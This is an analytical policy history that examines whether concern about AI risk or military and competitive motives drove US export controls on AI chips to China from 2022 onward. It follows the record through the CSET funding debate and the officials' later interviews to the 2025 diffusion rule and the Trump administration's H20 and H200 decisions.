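Military motives explain the choice of chips less well. A commenter on the first rule pointed out that Chinese military systems mostly rely on older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. BIS conceded that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but said such chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. That answer explains a control on supercomputers better than one that singles out chips for training AI.

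By 2023 BIS had made this purpose explicit, saying it was revising the thresholds "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled". It described the lower tier as chips that a developer with enough resources could use to train large-scale AI systems. It also asked how to narrow the control to cover only chips of concern for such training.

To write and revise the rules this way, officials had to believe that computing power matters to AI progress. The original link-speed condition also suggests that they had some understanding of how developers train large models. But a military planner could have had the same belief and understanding without fearing what such models might do by themselves.

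Unlike someone worried about losing control of AI, such a planner would also care about running finished models, since an army needs to use its AI after training it. BIS did not limit memory speed, which matters for running models, and this left room for the H20. That choice looks slightly more like AI risk concern. But in 2023 much of the AI industry also treated training as the main constraint, so this is weak evidence at best.

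The way BIS set the thresholds is stronger evidence against AI risk concern as a motive. If officials had wanted to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability, they would probably have started from the total compute needed to train a dangerous model. The total compute a developer can use depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, and how long it runs them. Neither rule limited how many chips below the thresholds anyone could buy, so a determined buyer could make up for slower chips with more of them. Such a limit would have been difficult to enforce, and BIS may never have considered one.

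### Why BIS tightened the controls in 2023

The simplest explanation for the new chip test is that Nvidia had designed around the old one. This explains why BIS removed the link-speed condition and, together with its worry about clusters of smaller chips, why it added the density measure, without assuming that anyone had become more afraid of AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that the administration was considering restrictions on the A800, so officials were already working on the problem nearly four months before the rule came out.

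That report also makes it hard to attribute much of the change to Huawei. On 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The phone embarrassed Washington and probably made it harder for officials to weaken the new rules. But its processor was not an AI training chip, and it has no obvious connection to the removal of the link-speed condition. The phone is more relevant to the controls on chipmaking equipment, but the United States had already reached its arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands on those in January. The phone may have affected the timing or strictness of the final rules, but it can't explain most of their design.

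Members of Congress gave BIS conflicting messages. In a September 2023 letter, a group of House Republicans urged BIS to cut Huawei and SMIC off from American technology completely, which the October package did not do. In the public comments on the first rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that it was too broad and would damage American industry. BIS promised to keep the controls as focused as possible. Pressure from critics of China made some tightening politically attractive, but the September letter's demands concerned named companies, not chip density or cloud customers.

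The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the list of countries because of smuggling and evasion. It cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The Financial Times had reported in March 2023 that the voice-recognition company iFlytek was renting access to A100s and that SenseTime was using subsidiaries to buy restricted components. Both companies were among the 28 organisations that BIS had singled out in October 2022.

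### Research on evasion

Three researchers whose other work concerned AI risk, Tim Fist, Lennart Heim and Erich Grunewald, were writing about the same loopholes. In June 2023 Fist and Heim, with the China analyst Jordan Schneider, described smuggling and cloud rental in *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*. The article may have been part of the reporting BIS had in mind, but the Financial Times had covered some of the same ground three months earlier, and officials could have learned about both subsidiaries and rented chips from newspapers alone.

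On 4 October 2023 Grunewald and Michael Aird published a longer report on chip smuggling for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They recommended a registry of AI chips, more money for BIS, stricter checks by exporters, inspections of buyers and a licence requirement for exports to important third countries. Thirteen days later, BIS imposed licence requirements on dozens of third countries and added warning signs for exporters to look for, but it did not create a registry.

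The report almost certainly came too late to produce the country list. BIS could hardly have written such a complex rule, answered 78 topics of public comment and cleared the text with other agencies in under two weeks. Nvidia had also disclosed in August that it needed licences to sell A100s and H100s to some customers in the Middle East, so the government had begun restricting sales to third countries before Grunewald and Aird published. They might have shared drafts with officials earlier, but the match between their recommendation and the rule is not evidence that they did.

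Heim's proposal for cloud providers also appeared too late to influence the rule. On 20 October, three days after the rule, he and Janet Egan proposed that these companies verify the identity of customers who used enough compute to train frontier models, and report high-risk ones to the government. They wanted this partly to close gaps in the export controls and partly to warn the government of sudden advances in AI, wherever the developer came from. BIS had already asked about nearly the same thing, including "know your customer" requirements and thresholds for training compute. On 24 October, Fist and Grunewald published a plan to use a chip registry and random inspections to prevent smuggling, neither of which BIS had adopted in the rule.

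When BIS explained how it had revised the chip test, it credited a technical advisory committee of outside experts. For the changes more generally, it cited public comments, open-source reporting, the intelligence agencies, discussions with allies and its experience enforcing the first rule. Researchers could have reached officials through several of these channels, but BIS did not name any researchers. Nothing in the public record shows that a binding clause of the 2023 rule began as a researcher's proposal.

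The hardware question, by contrast, is hard to trace to newspapers or to Nvidia's redesigned chips. People working on AI risk were already familiar with the idea of using features of chips to police large training runs. In March 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had proposed that chips keep records of training, so that inspectors could check whether a developer had broken agreed limits on large models. BIS's example of 256 chips behind a slow connection used a different mechanism for a similar purpose.

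In January 2024 the research organisation RAND published a paper on hardware limits of this kind, with Heim among its authors. Its subtitle repeated the wording of BIS's question almost exactly, and one of its two main designs restricted chips to a fixed group, much as BIS had suggested. The paper came after the rule, so it could not have inspired the question and may have been a response to it. But somebody had already given BIS a worked-out example, with a number of chips, a speed limit and a method of enforcing it. That person knew this small field well and either worked in the government or was in touch with people who did.

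## The people and research groups said to have carried AI risk concern into the controls

Several people who knew the AI risk field well were working in the White House while BIS prepared the first rule. Jacob Davis based his case in Jacobin on their careers and what they had written before taking office. Readers can check most of it against grant records, think-tank papers, congressional testimony and later interviews.

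### Davis's argument

Many commentators had put the October 2022 rule down to what Davis, in Jacobin, called "more conventional protectionist and anti-China elements". His own explanation runs as follows:

- Donors worried about AI risk paid for CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University.
- From 2019 on, three people connected with the centre, Jason Matheny, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, recommended export controls on semiconductors.
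- In 2021 Matheny and Khan took White House jobs dealing with technology and national security.
- The rule that BIS released in October 2022 matched their advice.

Davis concluded that longtermists had strongly influenced the rule. He allowed that they might not have produced it directly, but thought it at least bore "the stamp of their enthusiastic approval and close monitoring". By 2024 he was more confident, and wrote in Jacobin that CSET members and alumni in the White House were "ideally situated to dictate the contents of the controls".

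People can approve of a rule they had no part in making, so the weaker conclusion is little evidence of where the rule came from. The stronger conclusion holds only if these officials wanted the controls because they feared an AI catastrophe, which Davis mostly assumed. The fear he describes, of authoritarian regimes with advanced AI, counts as AI risk concern only under the broad definition.

### Who paid for CSET

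Davis is right about the funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, and Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures recorded another $8 million in January 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million more and listed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The three grants total almost $102 million. CSET described Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

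The donor's motive is therefore on record, but there is no sign that the donor asked for chip controls. According to its description, the launch grant was for nonpartisan analysis of technology and security for the government and the media, starting with AI. The description does not mention chips, export controls or China.

A donor can also influence a think tank's work by choosing whom to back. Matheny, CSET's first director, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Davis quotes him as saying that "it's hard to think of a topic more important than human survival". Open Philanthropy's money went to someone who shared its worries and already knew how to talk to security officials. Matheny had already written to the Commerce Department about chips when *Supporting a New Technology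 Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) announced the first grant on 28 February 2019.

### What they recommended

That letter, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (Matheny, 2019), advised against controlling AI chips. It responded to a BIS notice asking which new technologies the bureau should control. Matheny argued that the vast majority of exported chips would never threaten anyone's security or human rights, and that a control would push China into making its own. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight, China used its own processors, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Matheny preferred to control chipmaking equipment, because a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made over 90 per cent of it and it was hard to copy or steal.

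Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave much the same advice a year later. It called equipment controls a high priority and warned that broad controls on AI chips would be counterproductive unless equipment controls came first.

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, April 2020) gives the fullest explanation of the strategy. If China could not buy the machines to make advanced chips, it would have to keep buying the chips from democracies. Those countries could then refuse to supply China's army and surveillance agencies while selling to other Chinese buyers. Khan and Flynn estimated that equipment controls would cut China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, and from 3 to 0.2 per cent after adjusting for how advanced the chips were. Their plan depended on continuing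 to sell chips to China, because ending those sales would give Chinese factories more reason to make replacements.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) wanted officials to presumptively deny export licenses for the most advanced lithography machines, but to permit most chip exports for peaceful commercial uses. He warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry". In a comment for China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage*, he similarly said that policymakers needed to understand the technology well enough to keep controls targeted.

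Matheny and Khan also testified to Congress, asking it to support equipment controls so that democracies would stay at the leading edge. Matheny (2020) addressed the House Budget Committee in *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, and Khan (2021) addressed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee six months later in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*.

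| Document | Advice on chips for China | Reasons given for controls | Where AI safety comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's letter, January 2019 | No controls on AI chips for now | Democracies' lead, security, human rights | Nowhere |
| Flynn, February 2020 | Refuse only dangerous uses and users | Democracies' lead, security, human rights | Nowhere |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Refuse the army and surveillance agencies, sell to others | Democracies' lead, weapons, surveillance | Nowhere |
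| Matheny's testimony, September 2020 | None | Democracies' lead | As a subject for federal research |
| Khan, January 2021 | Permit civilian sales, monitor AI chips | Democracies' lead, weapons, human rights, secure supplies | As a reason to monitor AI chips and refuse some buyers |
| Khan's testimony, March 2021 | Refuse technology to human rights abusers | Democracies' lead, human rights | As a subject for research and for talks with China |

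All six documents cite the need to keep democracies ahead, and five also cite security threats or human rights. Three mention AI safety, but only Khan's January 2021 paper uses it as a reason to control chips.

Such a count probably understates how much the writers cared about safety, since someone worried about extinction would still use other arguments with Congress or the Commerce Department. Their other requests are better evidence of how much they cared. Matheny asked the House committee for federal research on AI safety. Khan told the Senate that AI systems were "fragile and error-prone", and he wanted the United States to seek ways to work with China to avoid "races to the bottom". Davis found it paradoxical that Khan proposed this alongside export controls. Cooperating with China on safety does nothing to keep China behind, so the proposal suggests that Khan had some concern about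 AI itself. How much is unclear, because many engineers worry about unreliable software without expecting it to cause human extinction.

### Khan's safety proposal

Khan made a safety argument that counts as AI risk concern even on the strict definition. In a box headed "An AI Governance Proposal", he suggested that the United States and its allies make sellers report who in countries of concern was buying the chips needed to train cutting-edge AI, and how many. Governments could then restrict sales to anyone developing AI for military purposes, or so unsafely that it might start "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". In such a race, developers skip precautions because they fear losing to one another.

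Khan had learned such arguments among others who held them. Two months later he co-authored *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review of the US government's tools for shaping AI. It came from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Flynn had been assistant director. The acknowledgements thank Matheny, Flynn and Luke Muehlhauser, who handled Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant to CSET.

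In a note to the box, Khan suggested a performance threshold that only server-grade chips would meet, since only clusters of those chips could train advanced AI. BIS set its threshold at nearly the same level in October 2022. Khan had also called the foreign direct product rule the simplest and most powerful way to enforce such a control, and BIS used that rule too. By then he was working on technology policy at the National Security Council. No other document comes as close to connecting an AI safety argument with the scope of the first rule.

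The connection is still not very strong. BIS had used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei before Khan wrote the paper. Anyone who wanted to limit large-scale AI training in China for military reasons would have chosen the same chips. Khan's example of a dangerous project was a foreign government using AI to find security holes for cyber attacks on the United States and its allies. BIS also left out the parts of the proposal that only a concern for safety would explain, which were the sales reports and judging buyers by how safely they developed AI.

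### How closely the rule followed the advice

The rule matched CSET's advice on which chips to restrict but departed from it on the main point, sales to ordinary Chinese companies. Every one of these papers that discussed selling them AI chips favoured continuing, but BIS stopped nearly all such sales. Matheny and Flynn had wanted equipment controls to come first, but the government restricted the A100 by letter six weeks before the rule covered any equipment. Controls on lithography, the priority in Khan's and Flynn's papers, had to wait for Japan and the Netherlands. Khan had also proposed vetting large purchases of cloud computing, but BIS did not adopt this.

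Khan and Matheny may have changed their minds in office, where they had access to intelligence and saw AI improve quickly. If so, their earlier papers are poor evidence of what they wanted in 2022, and Davis's comparison between the papers and the rule is much less convincing.

Davis also relied on the wording of the rule, quoting a passage from the preamble about Chinese supercomputers that he said could easily have come from a CSET paper. The passage is about weapons, and Davis added that the preamble also covered surveillance. Neither concern is about AI as a danger in its own right. BIS had been linking Chinese supercomputers to nuclear weapons since 2015, four years before CSET existed, so if either borrowed from the other, it was probably CSET.

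### The National Security Commission on AI

Davis's other main piece of evidence is the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was a member. According to the law firm MassPoint, the commission's 2019 report recommended export controls to "protect specific U.S. and allied AI hardware advantages", above all in chipmaking equipment. Matheny had given BIS the same advice in January.

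Davis also quoted the commission as saying the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. He dated the quotation to 2019, but it comes from the final report of March 2021. The quotation counts against his argument, because Jake Sullivan said in a September 2022 speech that a lead of that size was too small.

It is also unclear whether the commission spoke for longtermists. Matheny was one of fifteen members, who included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and a former deputy secretary of defense. Davis pointed to Schmidt's links with longtermist organisations and his remarks about AI safety. Some effective altruists replied that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and seemed to regard AI like the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its rivals. Others thought it fair to count him because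 he had warned that AI might threaten human existence. These readers disagreed about much else in the article, but at least one who was sympathetic to effective altruism accepted that CSET had contributed a great deal to the October 2022 controls.

### Whether holding office shows authorship

Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, where he led national security work in the science policy office. He left to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the rule came out in October. Khan became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council in April 2021 and was still there when the rule came out. Flynn never held a post in the administration. He ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the primary.

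Davis argued that advising on such a policy was part of Matheny's job. It was also part of the job of officials across several departments, including any who opposed the rule. Thea Kendler signed the October 2022 rule as assistant secretary of commerce, and her superior, Alan Estevez, had spent most of his career at the Defense Department. Matheny and Khan's White House jobs therefore gave them a chance to influence the rule, but don't show whether they did.

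Kevin Wolf fits the argument even less well, although Davis named him with Khan as one of the most significant advocates of controls to come out of CSET. Wolf stopped running export administration at BIS in 2017, before CSET existed. He became a senior fellow there in February 2022, eight months before the rule, and he did not work for the Biden administration. Davis cited testimony from February 2023 in which Wolf praised the controls and explained that BIS had avoided relying on one part of the export control statute so that it would not have to ask for public comments before publishing the rule. Any experienced export lawyer could have made that observation, and it has nothing to do with fear of AI.

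Wolf later took an interest in language models. After GPT-4 came out, he and Emily Weinstein proposed using existing controls to stop exporters from helping foreign weapons programmes with such models, according to WTTL's *Catch-All Rules as Solution to AI Export Controls*. He also co-wrote the frontier AI paper of July 2023. But both publications came after the October 2022 rule, and the first was about ordinary weapons controls.

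### What the officials have said since

The best evidence of who made the rule comes from Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said the process began in 2021 with a small group who believed computing power was important. He named himself, Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins.

This confirms that Khan took part, which was not clear from his job title. It also adds two people who probably mattered more than the ones Davis singled out. Buchanan had worked at CSET, and Chhabra had co-written a CSET paper on technology alliances that Matheny cited in his House testimony. At least three of the five people Buchanan named therefore had ties to CSET. Buchanan did not list Matheny, but he remembered Matheny asking whether the government could find ten more opportunities of the same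 kind.

According to Buchanan, the group became convinced between 2018 and 2020. The strongest signal was a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which describe how reliably a model improves as its developers use more computing power. Dario Amodei wrote it with colleagues, several of whom later founded Anthropic with him. GPT-3 came out a few months afterwards and seemed to support its findings. CSET's *AI Chips*, published in April 2020, had already made a related case, calling it "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips. It presented this as a matter of national competitiveness.

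Buchanan said that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" while COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most of Washington. Other agencies needed persuading, and in one meeting someone called him "Professor Buchanan" and said that he had worked out the theory but they were dealing with practice. Buchanan wanted to go further than Sullivan did. With hindsight, he would have used performance density in the first rule instead of waiting until 2023, and acted sooner to restrict the fast memory that AI chips need.

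Buchanan may have exaggerated his group's part, since he was speaking after events had made the policy look far-sighted. If he is broadly right, the rule would probably have come later or taken a different form without a handful of officials who believed computing power was central to AI progress. Military planners might have secured some kind of control without them, but perhaps not one aimed at AI training chips two months before ChatGPT was released.

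By September 2025, Chhabra had moved from the National Security Council to head national security policy at Anthropic. That month, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said that "a big focus" in 2022 had been the development of language models and where it was heading. But he said the easiest thing for people to understand was that computers with these chips could model nuclear explosions and design weapons, which was true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls".

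Chhabra, one of the rule's main advocates, was thus saying that the military use BIS had stressed most in 2022 could not by itself explain the control on chips. His account is probably accurate, though he had some incentive to give it. It made him look prescient, and his employer wanted chip controls kept and tightened. But few former officials gain by admitting that the government emphasised one reason when another was a big part of its thinking. He had also brought up large language models in public a week before the rule, before anyone could have known how important they would become.

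Buchanan, by contrast, said the government's stated reasons, including nuclear weapons and codebreaking, were "completely true", and that the controls made sense without assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Yet in a December 2024 interview published by The Cipher Brief (2024), he too cited the chip controls as proof that the White House was thinking about AI before ChatGPT. The two men mainly disagree about how far the weapons argument could justify the controls.

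### Expecting powerful AI and fearing it

Both accounts show that expectations of much more capable AI mattered before ChatGPT. When explaining the controls, neither man said he had worried about AI escaping human control.

Chhabra worried about China's government. He argued that Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting the security services after the businessman Jack Ma disappeared from public view, so any powerful AI they built would reach the army and the intelligence agencies. His main example was cyber attacks. He said the idea of staying two generations ahead had become popular after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major rival planning to fight it. He had given up the idea because he thought China was now such a rival.

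Buchanan said that a lead in computing power gives a country time, and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". He wanted the army and the intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI. He pointed out that Britain and France had invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it at the start of the Second. Amodei, by contrast, has argued that democracies should use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. If Buchanan had supported the controls mainly to allow time for that care, this would have been an obvious place to mention it.

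On the strict definition, the interviews support the view that belief in the importance of compute was a cause of the rule, but not that AI risk concern was. The result is less clear on the broad definition, because an official who expects AI to transform the world and does not want China's government to have it first resembles both the longtermists Davis describes and any official who thinks China is preparing for war.

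The officials' belief in the importance of compute owed a good deal to people who feared AI. Amodei and several of his co-authors were already known for their work on AI safety when they wrote the scaling paper, and donors worried about AI risk funded CSET while Khan learned about chips there. It is hard to say how much the rule depended on this work and money. OpenAI had published the scaling results for anyone to read, including people who welcomed them. Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan had all built careers in or around national security without CSET's help. If AI risk donors changed the rule by supporting any one person, it was probably Khan, who came from intellectual property law and physics and made his name in chip policy at CSET.

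The people whose fear of catastrophe is best documented are not the ones whose work on the rule is best documented, which weakens Davis's argument. Matheny talked openly about human survival but left before the rule was finished, and Flynn was never in government. Chhabra and Buchanan were central to the effort and talk about rivalry with China. Khan had written about AI safety and worked on the rule, but he has not publicly explained why he supported it.

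Outside analysts saw early on that the chip controls were about AI. In December 2022, analysts writing for Lawfare attributed them to the importance of GPUs for deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. Others have focused mainly on Sullivan's role. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* begins its history of the controls with his call for as large a lead as possible in technologies like AI. Both explanations could be true even if no one in the White House feared an AI catastrophe.

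### The "doomer" accusation

From 2025 people with very different politics from Davis's made a similar charge. In September 2025 Nvidia said that the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world, was based on doomer science fiction. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. Nvidia was objecting to a bill that would have made chip companies serve American buyers first, and it compared the bill to the diffusion rule. BIS had issued that rule in January 2025, so Nvidia's charge was not about the rules of 2022 and 2023. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained more generally that respected people had done harm by spreading doomer stories, but he didn't mention any particular rule.

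Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, and the 2022 controls caught it off guard, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). That surprise fits Buchanan's account of a small group inside the government better than it fits a public campaign by think tanks. But it is weak evidence, because Nvidia could have missed a public campaign, and CSET's published papers would have led it to expect controls on equipment.

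David Sacks, who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, linked Biden's AI policy as a whole to effective altruism and pointed out that officials who had worked on it later went to Anthropic. His main example was also the diffusion rule. The Trump administration had withdrawn that rule in May 2025 and was promoting American chip exports, and Sacks was also quarrelling with Anthropic over AI regulation. Blaming the old policy on a small and unpopular movement suited him, because chip sales are easier to defend when their opponents seem worried about far-fetched scenarios rather than China's army.

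Chhabra did join Anthropic, as Sacks said, but that does not show what Chhabra feared in 2022. He took the job after leaving government, and Anthropic had good reason to hire a China specialist who already supported chip controls.

The accusation also leaves out supporters of the controls who have no evident connection to AI safety. One is David Feith, who was in charge of technology policy on Trump's National Security Council in early 2025. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and national security advantages.

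## Export rules after 2023 as a test of what the controls depended on

Feith's example shows that an official can defend the controls without any visible interest in AI safety, but not what the controls would have looked like if no official had shown any. Later events provide two rough tests. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule on AI exports, while its officials were talking openly about the dangers of AI. Then President Trump took over, dropped Biden's AI safety policy and had to decide which export controls to keep.

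### Two proposals in 2024

BIS first proposed two rules based on Biden's executive order. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that were training large models that could help with cyber attacks. In September it proposed that companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or owning very large computing clusters, report every quarter on their plans, security and safety tests. Unlike either chip rule, the September proposal would have burdened American developers partly for the sake of safety, although BIS also justified it by the armed forces' need for reliable AI. BIS had not completed either proposed rule when Biden left office.

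### How the diffusion rule worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any country. But companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy them without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. Officials would still presume that a licence should be denied for China and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

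Every other country faced a national limit. Officials would presume approval until a country had received chips with a combined processing score of 790 million, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and would then refuse further applications until the end of 2027. A government could double its limit by promising to protect the chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the limit.

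Companies that accepted strict security measures could apply for a separate allowance, which would rise to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by 2027. BIS set these allowances so that the clusters they allowed would stay about twelve months behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. An American cloud company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of allies.

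BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. The same threshold had determined which developers had to report under Biden's executive order. American and allied companies could still store such weights in most countries if they met security requirements. Unpublished weights were exempt if the model was weaker than the best one whose weights anyone could download.

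### The dangers BIS named

In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that more capable models would help "malicious actors" threaten American security. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI could support military operations, cyber attacks and mass surveillance, and could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" seeking weapons of mass destruction. It justified the control on weights with the example of a terrorist organisation that might gain permanent access to a model's full capabilities.

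Loss of control is not on that list, nor is it mentioned in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). BIS came closest when it quoted a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections. That could include accidents, but accidents are very different from an AI system deceiving its operators.

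BIS could have cited loss of control more easily in a rule for the whole world than in its earlier rules aimed at China, and Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as a risk more than a year earlier. But the reason would still have been awkward, because BIS was leaving American developers free to train any model they liked at home.

BIS did give one reason based on safety. It wrote that slowing the technology's spread would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and to develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread worldwide. Dario Amodei later made a similar argument about how to use a lead, though BIS did not require anyone to use the time that way.

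### Did it fit AI risk concern better?

The diffusion rule is better evidence of AI risk concern than either earlier rule, even on the strict definition, because BIS was now worried about misuse by terrorists and amateurs as well as by China's armed forces. Unlike the earlier rules, it controlled model weights, and it took into account the total computing power a buyer could assemble.

Other parts of the rule fit poorly with a concern about AI risk. BIS chose the 18 favoured countries for their measures against diversion and their willingness to use AI in support of shared security interests, without considering whether they regulated AI for safety. Its conditions for large buyers mainly addressed theft and resale. BIS exempted published model weights, even though a terrorist could download them without stealing anything, because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks.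 One benefit it cited was that independent researchers could study the safety of such models.

The worldwide licence requirement could also have been simply a stronger measure against smuggling, since the Bureau of Industry and Security again cited reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. In its press release, Jake Sullivan said the rule ensured that "frontier AI training infrastructure" stayed in the United States and closely allied countries, but someone who wanted to keep an industrial and military lead would have wanted the same thing. The twelve-month lag also fits both motives, because it preserves a lead and provides time to make models safer.

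BIS wrote that it had based the 2022 and 2023 controls on a finding that foreign military and intelligence services could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips, and that the new rule instead concerned quantities large enough to train the most advanced models. This doesn't quite match Tarun Chhabra's recollection that language models were a big focus in 2022. An agency has some incentive to repeat the reasons it first gave, but by 2025 officials had little need to hide an interest in large models.

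The comparison also weakens one explanation for why BIS did not mention AI risk in 2022, that export control law favours military reasons. BIS wrote about misuse by terrorists and amateurs in the 2025 diffusion rule, which it issued under the same statute. But the models of 2022 would have been little help to a terrorist, and officials may have become more worried in the 27 months between the rules. The diffusion rule is good evidence of what BIS would write once fear of catastrophic misuse was common in the government, but we can infer little from it about what officials feared in October 2022.

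### What Trump dropped and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, ending the reporting requirements it had placed on developers. Three days later he ordered a review of the policies adopted under it and made American dominance in AI the government's aim.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries that Biden had put in a second tier. The same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export law. The diffusion rule remained law for another 18 months, during which companies had to judge for themselves how much legal risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren,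 a Democrat, asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether a press release announcing such a change was itself legally a rule.

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 remained. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. The new administration had also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List in March 2025, saying that it developed large AI models for defence purposes. The institute had called for research into the risks of superintelligence in 2019, so officials who mainly feared careless developers would have had some reason to leave it off the list.

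The controls survived under officials who openly rejected Biden's approach to AI safety, which suggests that military and competitive motives were enough to sustain them. Their survival doesn't show that those motives created the controls, because keeping a rule is much easier than making one. In 2022 someone had to persuade several departments to accept that American companies would lose sales. By 2025 that argument was over, and any official who wanted to repeal the controls would have had to explain to Congress why China should get the chips.

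People worried about AI risk also kept some influence after January 2025. Those in the White House had lost their jobs, but Anthropic and several think tanks continued to press for chip controls. The change of government is therefore an imperfect test of how much the controls depended on this influence, because it removed only part of it.

### The H20

The Trump administration's first big decision about chips for China tightened the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the H20, the chip designed to stay just below the 2023 thresholds, would need a licence. According to Nvidia, the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had been citing this concern since 2015, and it was unrelated to AI escaping control.

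About three months later, the administration reversed the policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

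Lutnick's second argument is close to what Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn recommended at CSET in 2020, though they would have combined the sales with strict controls on chipmaking equipment. People funded by AI risk donors had once advised selling chips to China, so it is hard to treat the sales as proof that officials had stopped caring about AI risk.

### The H200

Trump went much further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has a processing score of 15,824, more than three times the main threshold in the 2023 rule and nearly seven times the H20's score. The chips passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

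The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January, allowing case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers would not have to wait longer for their chips
- shipments to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States
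- the buyer would screen anyone who used the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips before export.

The laboratory only had to confirm that the chips performed as the exporter had stated. None of the conditions concerned the safety of the AI that a buyer might train on the chips. BIS said the change was necessary for the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but it said very little about how selling China faster chips would protect that leadership.

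Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling the chips to China. In April 2026 he said that to "concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News. Nvidia would have earned billions from the sales. Opponents who wanted to preserve the American lead replied that the chips would give Chinese laboratories the computing power they lacked. Both sides were mainly arguing about how to compete with China.

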